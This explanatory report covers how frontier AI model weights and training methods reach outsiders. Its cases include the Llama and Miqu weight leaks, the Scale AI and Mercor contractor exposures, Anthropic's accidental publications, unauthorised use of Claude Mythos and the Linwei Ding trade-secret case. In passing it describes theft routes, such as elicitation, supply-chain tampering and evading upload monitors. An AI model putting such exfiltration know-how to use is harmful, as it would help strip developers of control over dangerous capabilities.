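# How the Weights and Training Methods of Frontier AI Models Become Known to Outsiders

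## What AI developers keep secret, and how it can reach outsiders

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, sell access to their models but keep the models private. A customer sends a question to the company's computers and gets back an answer, but never holds the model and learns little about how the company made it. Outsiders have still obtained some of what the companies keep private, or tried to. Business partners have passed on files, employees have copied documents, engineers have taken their know-how to competitors, and people inside the companies have talked to reporters.

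The companies guard the information partly for profit. They and many others also treat secrecy as a safety measure, mostly for what they call frontier models. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most capable models existing when it is developed. Last year's frontier model may therefore be ordinary now.

### Model weights

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word or a piece of one. The function contains an enormous quantity of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which are more or less random before training. During training, the computer predicts the next token in a real text, compares the prediction with the actual token, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions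 of tokens. The weights hold what the model has learned, and the program that runs the finished function is short by comparison. Anyone with the weights file and enough hardware can run the model.

The computing power (or "compute"), data and methods that make a model expensive to develop all go into producing the weights file. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the file avoids these costs, which a rival would have to pay again to reproduce the model. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the hardware to run the model, at an estimated cost (in 2024) of under half a cent per thousand tokens, and the architecture, meaning the structure the weights fit into. The layout of the file may reveal the architecture.

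Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, show that a large model can run on little hardware. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, in July 2025. Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, relayed a developer's report that a compressed version ran at a usable speed on two high-memory Apple computers. Serving thousands of customers takes far more hardware, but someone who steals a model's weights may not plan to offer it to customers.

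### Training details

Training details are everything non-public about how a developer made a model: the architecture, the data, the amount of compute, the methods, and the experiments that failed, since a rival who knows that an idea doesn't work can skip it. The methods are usually the most valuable part. A second RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls these algorithmic insights, which it defines as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The definition excludes raw datasets, weights and anything already public. The study sorts the insights by the stage of a model's life at which they apply. Because current examples are secret, the illustrations here are older ideas that their inventors published.

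**Pretraining** is the long first phase, in which the model learns from a huge body of text. A developer with a fixed compute budget must choose between a bigger model and more text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) settled the question for a while. After training over 400 models of different sizes, the researchers found that a model twice the size should get twice the training text. Most large models of the day had been trained on far too little text for their size. As a test, the researchers trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on the same compute budget as Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion, but with four times the data. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tasks.

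*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb, about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Training compute *C* is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. Setting *D* = 20*N* gives *C* = 120*N*², so a developer with four times the compute should build a model twice as large and train it on twice as much text. This insight was worth a great deal in 2022, but developers now treat it as a starting point and often go well past 20 tokens per parameter on purpose, because a small model trained on a lot of text costs less to run.

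**Post-training** adjusts the model after that first phase. A pretrained model continues whatever text it is given, so it may not answer a question. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI addressed this in three steps. First, people write good answers and the model trains on them. Next, people rank several of the model's answers, and a separate model learns to predict their rankings. Finally, the original model trains to produce answers that the separate model scores highly. Human judges preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

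**Inference** means running the finished model. One example that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list is speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them, keeping those it accepts. Checking several tokens at once takes less time than generating them one by one, so the large model answers faster on the same hardware.

### Why the two travel differently

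A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 10¹² bytes, or 1 terabyte. At 8 bits per byte, that is 8 × 10¹² bits, so a line that carries 1 gigabit (10⁹ bits) per second needs 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, to transfer it. Using two bytes per parameter would double both the file size and the transfer time.

Real file sizes are close to this. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters and takes up 958.52 gigabytes. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Moonshot therefore stores each K3 parameter in a little over half a byte, and the same line would transfer the file in about three and a half hours.

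A few hours isn't long, so the size of the file helps the defender mainly by making a transfer easier to notice. An answer to a customer is a few kilobytes, so a terabyte leaving the same machines should stand out. But a terabyte also fits on a portable drive, so watching the network is not enough. RAND adds that most people who use the weights never need to read the file. A company can keep it on a few servers and let staff query the model through an interface that doesn't permit copying.

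The sentence "Whenever you double the model, double the training text" states the pretraining insight in 55 characters, or 55 bytes, which makes it roughly 18 billion times smaller than the trillion-parameter file. A person can say it in a few seconds without using a network, and no network monitor would notice it if it were sent over one.

Some insights are much bulkier. A complete custom training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which is too much to pass on in conversation. At about 40 characters a line, though, it takes up only a megabyte or two and would fit in an email. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong relation between an insight's size and its importance. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Participants in their workshop attested that this idea was compact enough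 to have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

Insights are also found in more places than weights are. The same training recipe may exist in code, in an internal document, in chat messages, on a meeting-room screen and in the memory of everyone who worked on it. Many of those people need it to do their jobs. The standard remedy is compartmentalization, which means giving each person only the information their work requires. This fits poorly with research, where people make progress by combining each other's results.

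Weights and training methods are not entirely separate secrets, because someone who holds the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. Some insights also become visible to outsiders however well a company guards its documents. Once a developer sells a model that visibly reasons at length before it answers, every competitor knows that such a model is possible and worth building.

### What each is worth to a recipient

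Stolen weights immediately give the recipient a working model, which they can run and adapt to new tasks without doing any research. But the weights provide only that one model, which becomes outdated as its original developer and others release better ones.

An insight makes the recipient better at building models, potentially every later one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the human-feedback method. Someone who had obtained it before publication would have had no model to deploy, but could have improved any language model they trained from then on. The researchers therefore rate certain insights as more valuable, in some respects, than any single model. They add that a training recipe helps only those with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out.

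That condition probably matters a lot for pretraining insights. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much compute various improvements save. Most individual changes saved less than a factor of two at any scale. The big gains came from changes whose value grows with the size of the training run. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the older type of network it replaced at reaching an easy performance target, and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. The Chinchilla rule performs about as well as the rule it replaced at small scale and better only in large runs, so a thief with a small computing cluster would have gained almost nothing from it. These results rely on extrapolation (the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards), so the direction is more trustworthy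 than the exact factors.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms help only a developer with enough compute to use them. Capability is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the developer's algorithms and *T* is its training compute. A developer with *A* = 10 and *T* = 10 has a capability of 100. If it steals algorithms worth *A* = 100, its capability stays at 100 because its compute hasn't increased. A rival with *T* = 100 would get 10,000 from the same algorithms. The paper presents this as a limiting case, not an estimate, and suggests that the known insights may favour large training runs only because the developers who found them kept scaling up.

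Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue, however, that insights let a recipient make up for a shortage of hardware. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models by public accounts came close to leading American models on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the compute, partly because of better algorithms. But the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported covered only the final training run, and analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. The example suggests that insights can replace some compute for developers who already have a lot of it.

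Post-training and inference insights are the easiest for outsiders to use because they cost little to apply, and a small team can apply them to an open-weight model that someone else paid to pretrain. A recipient who can't use an insight may still sell it to someone who can.

### Leaks, insiders and human intelligence

A **leak** is the release of non-public information to outsiders without authorisation, whether deliberate or accidental. People can leak information they are authorised to access, as when an engineer sends a friend a document that the engineer is allowed to open but not to share. A company that chooses to publish its own weights is not leaking them.

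An **insider** is anyone with authorised access, such as an employee, a contractor or a partner firm. The term covers thieves, but also people who report dangers to the authorities and researchers who say too much at conferences. Former employees are harder to classify because they keep what they know after their access ends, and they may not realise which parts of it their old employer regards as its property. The legal term for such property is a **trade secret**, meaning information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.

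**Human intelligence** is the gathering of secrets through people, by recruiting, paying or pressuring them, placing an agent among them, or simply talking to them. Drawing sensitive facts out of someone in ordinary conversation without revealing the purpose is called **elicitation**. The SECURE Center (2025), an American research-security body, lists flattery, subtle questions and appeals to the target's expertise among the techniques. *CI Elicitation*, a counterintelligence pamphlet, warns that the target can never be sure whether the other person is passing the time or collecting intelligence. AI researchers are easy to approach this way because people in their field often discuss technical work openly, and it is normal for a stranger at a poster session to ask how something works.

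Hacking differs from all of these in that the attacker breaks into computer systems and needs no one inside to cooperate. **Distillation** is different again. Here a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's, collected by asking it a great many questions. That copies behaviour, sometimes very well, but the weights never leave their owner's servers. (A related technique, model extraction, does try to compute the hidden numbers from the answers. Researchers have recovered one component of some OpenAI models through ordinary paid access, and experts disagree about how much further the method could go.)

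Real operations mix these methods. An agent may befriend an employee only to get a password, then do the rest by hacking. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recount a case from outside AI in which Australian intelligence officers posed as aid workers in 2004, helped renovate government offices in East Timor, and hid listening devices in the cabinet room during negotiations over oil.

### Secrecy as a safeguard

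One reason people call secrecy a safeguard is that it can keep dangerous capabilities from being misused. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests, watch for abuse and cut off a customer. It can do none of this with a stolen copy, and it cannot get the copy back. Secrecy protects only the capabilities that freely downloadable models lack, and there are fewer of these whenever a stronger open-weight model appears. *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (Leung, 2026) described Kimi K3 as the largest open-weight model in the world, and the model is free to anyone with the hardware to run it.

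The other meaning is keeping a lead over rival companies or countries. Companies also want a lead for ordinary commercial reasons, so it is hard for an outsider to tell which motive they are acting on. A lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses it well, for instance to spend longer on testing, or if the rival would have done something worse with the same capability. Neither condition is obviously met, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on whether spreading general improvements in AI helps or harms society.

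The two purposes also require different kinds of secrecy. A developer can keep its lead despite a partial leak, and it has to hide an insight only until competitors find it themselves, which may take weeks or years. Secrecy meant to prevent misuse has to last as long as the capability is both dangerous and scarce, and a single copy of the weights on the open internet is enough to end that protection.

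## Files released through partners, contractors and publishing mistakes

In the two best-known leaks of model weights, the developer gave the file to selected outsiders, and someone then put a copy on the open internet. No one has shown that either leak involved a break-in.

### Llama

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA (later spelled Llama), a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. They matched or beat some much larger models in tests, including OpenAI's GPT-3, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI let outsiders use their newest models only over the internet, but Meta gave the weights to applicants it approved. It planned to judge, one by one, applications from universities, governments, civil society groups and industry laboratories, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful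 Large Language Model Leaks Online*. The models' licence allowed only non-commercial research.

At two bytes per parameter, the largest version takes up 130 gigabytes, which a 1-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 17 minutes. Once a researcher had downloaded the files, probably little except the licence prevented them from being shared.

On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking applications, someone posted a torrent of the model on the anonymous forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. A torrent lets people download a large file from one another instead of from a central server, so the file stays available as long as a few people keep sharing it. More torrents followed, and one user proposed that Meta add a torrent link to its page on GitHub, the site where programmers publish code. Vice called it the first time a major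 technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

Meta didn't deny the leak. A spokesperson told reporters that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", without naming anyone, and defended the policy of sharing models with researchers. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta also said it would not give up open AI research.

Meanwhile, the company tried to limit the spread through copyright law. On 20 March, a firm acting for Meta sent GitHub a notice against a repository (a project's folder of files), alleging that it hosted the model or helped people download it (Meta, 2023). The firm claimed that all or most of the repository's forks (copies made by other users) also infringed Meta's rights, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

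The notice could remove those pages, but not the copies people had already saved. If Meta had found a serious fault in Llama, it could have fixed the fault in a new version, but anyone who preferred the old version could have kept using it, because the file runs without contacting its developer. A court order against one website leaves the other copies where they are, and a single surviving copy is enough to start the sharing again. Weights released on purpose can't be recalled either, but a company planning an open release can test the model with that in mind and decide not to go ahead.

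### What harm followed

Experts mostly worried about how people might use the model. CyberScoop noted that fine-tuning it (training it further) for a harmful purpose would take some skill, but anyone able to run it could produce spam or disinformation. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thought Meta had ended up with the worst combination because the model was still relatively closed to the general public but open to every malicious person who looked for it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, pointed out that nobody fully knew what such models could do, so each widely distributed model gave people another chance to discover a dangerous ability.

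Three months later, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive about the misuse of Llama. In their strongest demonstration, ChatGPT refused to write a note in which the sender pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, but Llama wrote it. This shows what Llama would do for a fraudster, but not that a fraudster had used it. The actual uses they cited were by people who had automated their Tinder profiles and conversations, and in Alpaca, a Stanford chatbot built from Llama, which its makers took offline after it gave wrong and troubling answers. The senators conceded that the full scope of possible abuse "remains to be seen".

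This is thin evidence of harm, but misuse would be hard to detect, because someone who writes spam with a private copy leaves no record at Meta and the recipient can't easily tell which model wrote it. The leak's effect was limited in any case, because in July 2023 Meta released a successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download. Without the leak, the approval process could have prevented misuse for less than five months before a newer model from the same company was freely available.

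*Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues for wide access on the grounds that earlier open models had done far more good than harm. It adds that people with bad intentions would use the leaked files regardless of Meta's copyright, which careful researchers would respect. The Stanford team, for example, held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed the matter with Meta.

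Senators Blumenthal and Hawley doubted that "leak" was quite the right word. They wrote that Meta "should have known" the model would spread, and noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had described open models as key to the company's commercial success. It was a leak in the ordinary sense, because the person who posted the torrent had no permission to do so, but the senators have a point that the model's spread was foreseeable. They asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, what had prevented those researchers from sharing the files, and whether it had considered letting them use the model on Meta's own computers instead.

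### Miqu

The second leak began around 28 January 2024, when a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Someone posted a link to it on 4chan the same day. The instructions for prompting it matched those of models from Mistral, a French AI company, and some people guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantized". VentureBeat reported the speculation, including a theory that Mistral itself had leaked the model for publicity.

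The model did well enough in early tests to attract attention. According to The Decoder, it equalled or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open model, in most of them. In some it also beat Mistral Medium, a stronger model that Mistral sold access to, and in one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. The ranking is rough because these were quick tests by enthusiasts.

A few days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed where the files came from and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". To start working quickly with a few selected customers, Mistral had retrained Meta's Llama 2 and given them the result. Mensch called it an old model. Its pretraining had finished in September 2023, on the day Mistral released its first public model, Mistral 7B.

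The leaked file was a quantised copy of the model. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which makes the file smaller and lets it run on cheaper hardware, but reduces accuracy. Users soon converted the copy back to the usual 16-bit format, but this couldn't restore the lost precision, so Mistral still had a better version than anyone who had downloaded the leak. In the Hugging Face discussion *Might consider attribution*, several users begged Mensch for the original. The quantised copy was still quite usable, and one user reported running it on a rented server that cost $30 a month.

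The copy also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help an owner recognise its property. Mensch didn't explain how the watermark worked or whether it had led Mistral to the customer. Such a watermark might deter an employee who fears being caught or help a company decide whom to stop supplying, but it doesn't help get the file back.

Mistral apparently didn't try to get the model back. VentureBeat found the files still on Hugging Face after Mensch's statement. He had left a comment there suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution", rather than demanding their removal. Most people in the discussion loved this, although one angry user pointed out that they were celebrating a stolen model. By then other users had already reposted converted versions, so a takedown would have achieved little and would have annoyed programmers whose goodwill Mistral relied on. The leak also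 mattered less because Mistral had better models on the way, as Mensch hinted.

These accounts describe no harm to the public. Mistral had the most to lose, since people could now run, for free, a model comparable to one it charged for. Miqu was a retrained version of a model that Meta had already given away, so the leak probably added little for anyone seeking to misuse it.

The file still leaked when it went to a few customers instead of a large pool of researchers, because an employee of one customer released it. Access to a model on the developer's own computers, the alternative that Blumenthal and Hawley raised with Meta, would have kept outsiders from getting the weights in both cases. However, researchers who only receive answers can't study the model's internal workings, and a customer with confidential data may not want to send it to someone else's servers.

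### Training material held by data contractors

Developers also share training details with contractors, which they pay to find and manage the many people who write and rank answers for post-training. The work increasingly requires doctors, lawyers and other specialists. The workers need instructions about what counts as a good answer, and these instructions can reveal a good deal about the developer. If ten pages of a manual cover one type of mistake, the developer's model probably makes that mistake and the developer is trying to correct it.

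In 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI, one of the biggest contractors, had been running projects for Google, Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. The reporters reviewed 85 documents containing thousands of pages of internal instructions, training data and other project material, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. At least seven were confidential instruction manuals for work for Google. Outsiders could also edit some of the files. Contractors told Business Insider that the system was "incredibly janky". Scale AI probably used public links because they were faster than managing permissions for a large and changing workforce.

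These were real post-training details in the clients' own words. A competitor who read the manuals could have learned what Google asked its workers to reward, and perhaps saved some trial and error, but it would not have learned how Google pretrained its models. The journalists established that anyone with the link could open the documents, but they did not establish that any competitor had read them.

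The breach at Mercor in spring 2026 was a theft, not the result of a careless setting. Mercor, then three years old and valued at $10 billion, recruited experts in fields from medicine to literature to produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported on 2 April that the company had confirmed a breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data.

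The attackers got in by way of LiteLLM, a free piece of software that many companies build into their own systems. Someone had tampered with LiteLLM so that for a short time it contained code that stole passwords, and Mercor was among the companies affected. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack, and it is one of the routes that RAND's studies consider. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* attributes the tampering to a criminal group called TeamPCP and the theft from Mercor to another, Lapsus$. (In May 2026 TeamPCP also offered Mistral source code for sale. Mistral confirmed a break-in but said the stolen code did not come from its core repositories, according to CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026).)

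It is harder to say what the thieves learned about anyone's training methods. They allegedly took about 4 terabytes of data. TechCrunch saw a sample, which included material referring to Mercor's internal messages and videos that purportedly showed its workers in conversation with AI systems. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* concluded from this that the theft "very likely" exposed sensitive information about Mercor's clients. That conclusion is reasonable, but it is still an inference. Contractors have also claimed in lawsuits that the stolen data included screenshots of workers' computers. If so, some of the screenshots may show the tasks that workers were doing for Mercor's clients.

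Mercor has confirmed a breach, but the amount of data taken and most of its contents are known only from allegations and samples. The published descriptions support the claim that the stolen files included some likely to contain details of the training methods behind leading language models. They don't establish that a competitor obtained a particular method and used it. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) went beyond this evidence in describing the methods themselves as exposed.

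Meta stopped all its work with Mercor indefinitely while it investigated the breach, two sources told WIRED, whose report appears in AI News' *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026). A Meta spokesperson later confirmed the pause to the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI told WIRED that it was investigating its exposure but had not paused or ended its contracts, according to AI Directory. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was also investigating. By 23 April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions, mostly about personal data. Mercor disputes the claims as speculative and says it acted quickly to remedy the breach, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026).

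Investors seem to have been less troubled. Mercor lost Meta's business over the breach, but in July it was in talks that would double its valuation to $20 billion, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). AI companies still need this kind of data, and few firms can supply it on the scale they want.

That dependence makes contractors a weak point. A developer can restrict what each of its own employees sees, but Scale AI worked for Google, Meta and xAI at once, and Mercor worked for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Each contractor held material that its clients were trying to keep from one another. No single client controls how well the contractor protects all of it.

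### Anthropic's publishing mistakes

In late March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published internal material twice within a week. The first time, it left descriptions of an unreleased model in a publicly searchable file store. Fortune (2026) found a draft blog post there that called the model Claude Mythos. Fortune later reported that the store held close to 3,000 files. Many were leftovers from old blog posts, such as banners and logos, but Fortune also found information about product announcements and an invitation-only retreat.

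After the reporters contacted Anthropic, the company confirmed that it was testing the model with a few customers. A spokesperson called it "a step change" in performance and the most capable model the company had built. According to the draft, the model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Competitors therefore learned that the model existed and roughly what Anthropic thought of it. This may have helped them plan, but it gave them a few weeks' notice at most, because Anthropic announced the model publicly the next month. The reports describe announcements and publicity material, but no instructions for building the model.

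The second mistake involved Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers, which runs on the customer's computer and sends requests to a Claude model on a server. Companies that want to keep such a program's source code private usually publish the program in a compressed form that is hard for people to read. Version 2.1.88 of Claude Code included a source map, an extra file that made it possible to recover the readable original. Users noticed the file and obtained more than 512,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 files (The Hacker News, 2026).

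Anthropic confirmed the error on 31 March. It blamed the way it had packaged the release, "caused by human error, not a security breach", and said that no sensitive customer data or passwords had leaked. It withdrew the version promptly, but, as with Llama, copies had already spread. According to *Inside Claude Code*, people had by then copied the code more than 40,000 times on GitHub. At about 40 characters a line, the whole program is about 20 megabytes, which most people can download in seconds.

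Neither mistake released any weights. Claude Code's source shows how Anthropic builds a product around its models, including features it had not yet launched. A competitor could learn from how the program divides up a task or selects what to send to the model. But someone who copied all the code would still need a model to use with it, because Anthropic's models stayed on the servers.

### Using a model without holding it

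In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would let a limited number of organisations test the new model, under the name Claude Mythos Preview. It restricted access because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a handful of unauthorised people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement. They had used the model regularly since, though not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group had given Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as evidence.

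Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", but did not confirm that the access took place. Some headlines suggested it had confirmed more. The company also said it had no evidence of any effect on its core systems or of activity beyond the vendor's environment, The Next Web reported.

Even if Bloomberg's account is right in every detail, it describes unauthorised use of a hosted model and not a leak of weights. The group could send questions to Mythos and read the answers. It had no copy of the file, so it couldn't run the model elsewhere, retrain it or give it to the world as the 4chan user did with Llama. Anthropic could cut off the group's access, and without it the group would have only the answers it had saved. (With enough of these it could try distillation, but a handful of people building websites,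 which is reportedly what they did with the model, would collect far too few.)

This advantage depends on noticing the intruders. According to Tom's Hardware, the group kept to simple tasks so that Anthropic wouldn't detect it, and Fortune wrote on 23 April that the group still had access. While such access lasts, unapproved people can use the capability the developer was trying to restrict. The group could have asked the model for help with a cyberattack without having the weights.

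Fortune, citing Bloomberg, wrote that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed where to find Mythos partly from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor. If that is correct, the most concrete known use of the Mercor data was to help a few curious people find a model they weren't supposed to use, not to copy a training method.

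## Linwei Ding and the documents taken from Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand internal documents while he was preparing to run a technology company in China. Many of them described the supercomputers Google uses to train its AI models. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. The judge later threw out the espionage verdicts and sentenced him to one day short of a year in prison for the thefts. Ding is appealing.

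### Ding's job and his two other companies

Ding started at Google in May 2019. According to the original indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), he developed software that helped GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that most AI developers use) run efficiently. He was therefore allowed to see confidential information about the data centres' hardware, the software that ran it and the AI models it supported. Messages and testimony at the trial supported most of the indictment's allegations about his movements.

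The Wire China, whose account of the trial is the most detailed, reported that Ding had been talking to a recruiter in China since 2020. In May 2022, he spoke to the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that was looking for a chief technology officer. On 21 May, he uploaded 129 files of notes from his work laptop to a personal account. In June, Rongshu offered him the job at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month. He accepted but stayed at Google.

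That August, the chairman asked him about Google's internal document library and whether confidentiality rules applied to it. Ding answered that they covered the documents, "but knowledge is not, after one [leaves] the job". The law makes roughly the same distinction, but Ding was copying the documents and still worked at Google.

Ding spent nearly five months in China, from October 2022 to March 2023, and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. He resigned from Rongshu in late April 2023. By 30 May, according to the indictment, he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, and was acting as its chief executive. The Wire China dates the formal incorporation to October. Zhisuan proposed to build software for managing large groups of AI chips. A Chinese start-up programme called MiraclePlus bought 7 percent of it, and on 24 November Ding presented the company to investors in Beijing. Five days later,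 he circulated a Zhisuan document that mentioned Google's computing platform and continued, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He never told Google about either company.

### How Google found out

Google used software to detect employees uploading company files. Ding pasted text and screenshots into a note-taking program and uploaded the notes. A member of Google's security team testified that this removed identifying details the software relied on. There was also a lot of activity to search, because the software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day.

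Google did notice when Ding sent 66 more files to a personal account in early December 2023. On 8 December, an investigator questioned him by video while he was in China. Ding said he wanted a record of his work and wasn't planning to leave Google. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and the investigator closed the case. Six days later, he booked a one-way flight from San Francisco to Beijing for 7 January.

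An intern had been scanning Ding's badge at the office to make it look as though Ding was there. The indictment describes a Google system that was supposed to raise an alert when an employee's badge and computer were in different places, but according to The Wire China, Google failed to flag the mismatch.

Ding resigned on 26 December. Two or three days later, someone outside Google told the company about his presentation in Beijing. Investigators found the earlier uploads only after this tip, when they went back through his records. More than 19 months had passed since the first of these uploads and almost eight since the last. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight. If Ding had not promoted his Google experience in the presentation, he might well have left the country with the documents before anyone at Google knew he had them.

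### What he took

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* describes the trade secrets. They covered:

- Google's TPUs (tensor processing units), the chips it designs for AI, including their architecture and the systems built around them
- the systems in which Google uses GPUs
- the software that lets the chips communicate and carry out tasks
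- the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer
- SmartNIC, a network card that Google designed for fast communication inside its supercomputers

Large models don't fit on one chip, so engineers divide the work among thousands. The chips must keep exchanging results, and they sit idle while they wait for data. Better networking and scheduling therefore let a developer train a model faster on the same hardware. This information concerns the machines used for training. None of the categories consists of model weights or a recipe for training a particular model such as Gemini.

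The documents could have saved a rival time because they recorded design choices that Google had spent years working out. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported that prosecutors told the jury Ding could "skip huge parts of the design process". A large company that already designed chips would probably have benefited most. Google meant some of the chip designs to give it an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*.

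To build a supercomputer from the documents, a recipient would still have needed thousands of chips, a manufacturer for any design it copied, and engineers to write the software, because a specification describes a program but does not include its code. Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, testified that it was "very implausible" that someone could replicate the system, or even parts of it, from the documents in the charges.

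Novak was arguing for the defence, but Ding's own difficulties suggest that Novak was partly right. One Chinese company that considered hiring Ding replied that Google's engineers might not adapt well elsewhere because its infrastructure was so self-contained. In April 2023, when Ding had uploaded nearly all the documents, the investment firm Sinovation Ventures turned down his and Rongshu's project because the pitch left out too many technical details. Their plan also relied on buying Nvidia's GPUs, so the documents on Google's own chips would have been less useful to him than those on connecting and managing GPUs.

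### Five hundred files or fourteen thousand pages

News reports give very different figures for the size of the theft, mainly because they count different things. The March 2024 indictment cited more than 500 files. A replacement indictment in February 2025 raised this to more than 1,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. By the time of the trial, the government's total was 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. The figures are compatible because both indictments gave minimums, and the count probably rose as investigators worked through the account.

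The government claimed that 105 of these documents contained trade secrets. They came to 2,425 pages, which are the "more than two thousand pages" the Justice Department refers to. The charges therefore concerned about one in twelve of the documents and one in six of the pages. Prosecutors sorted the 105 documents into seven categories and, for each category, charged Ding with one count of theft of trade secrets and one count of economic espionage.

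### Were the documents secret?

The trial lasted 11 days. The defence said that Ding had taken notes to remember his work, as he had done since joining Google, and that he was thinking of starting a business, as many engineers in Silicon Valley do. His lawyer Lora Krsulich told the jury that being a bad employee is not a crime.

Ding's defence argued that the documents weren't trade secrets, partly because Google hadn't taken the reasonable steps to protect them that the legal definition requires. It pointed out that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents Ding copied, and that Google labelled confidential material inconsistently.

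The indictment lists Google's precautions, which included guards, badges, network monitoring and a confidentiality agreement that every employee signed. It also states that only employees whose work required it could see the trade secrets in the charges. That claim is hard to reconcile with the defence's figure, unless many of the widely available documents were outside the 105. The law requires a company to protect its secrets reasonably, but not to keep them from its own staff, and a secret can stay legally protected when it is shared among people who have promised confidentiality. But a document that 160,000 people can open is poorly protected against an insider, even if it remains a trade secret in law.

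Another of Ding's lawyers, Grant Fondo, said of the documents in closing, "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them." Prosecutors had no evidence that Ding had forwarded the alleged secrets to anyone, but they alleged that a product video he sent to MiraclePlus showed technology that Google had built. If so, he revealed what some of Google's technology does, but not necessarily how to build it.

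On 29 January 2026, after about three hours of deliberation, the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts. Ding asked Judge Vince Chhabria for an acquittal or a new trial, and on 29 June Chhabria denied both requests for the theft counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes him as finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files.

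### Theft and economic espionage

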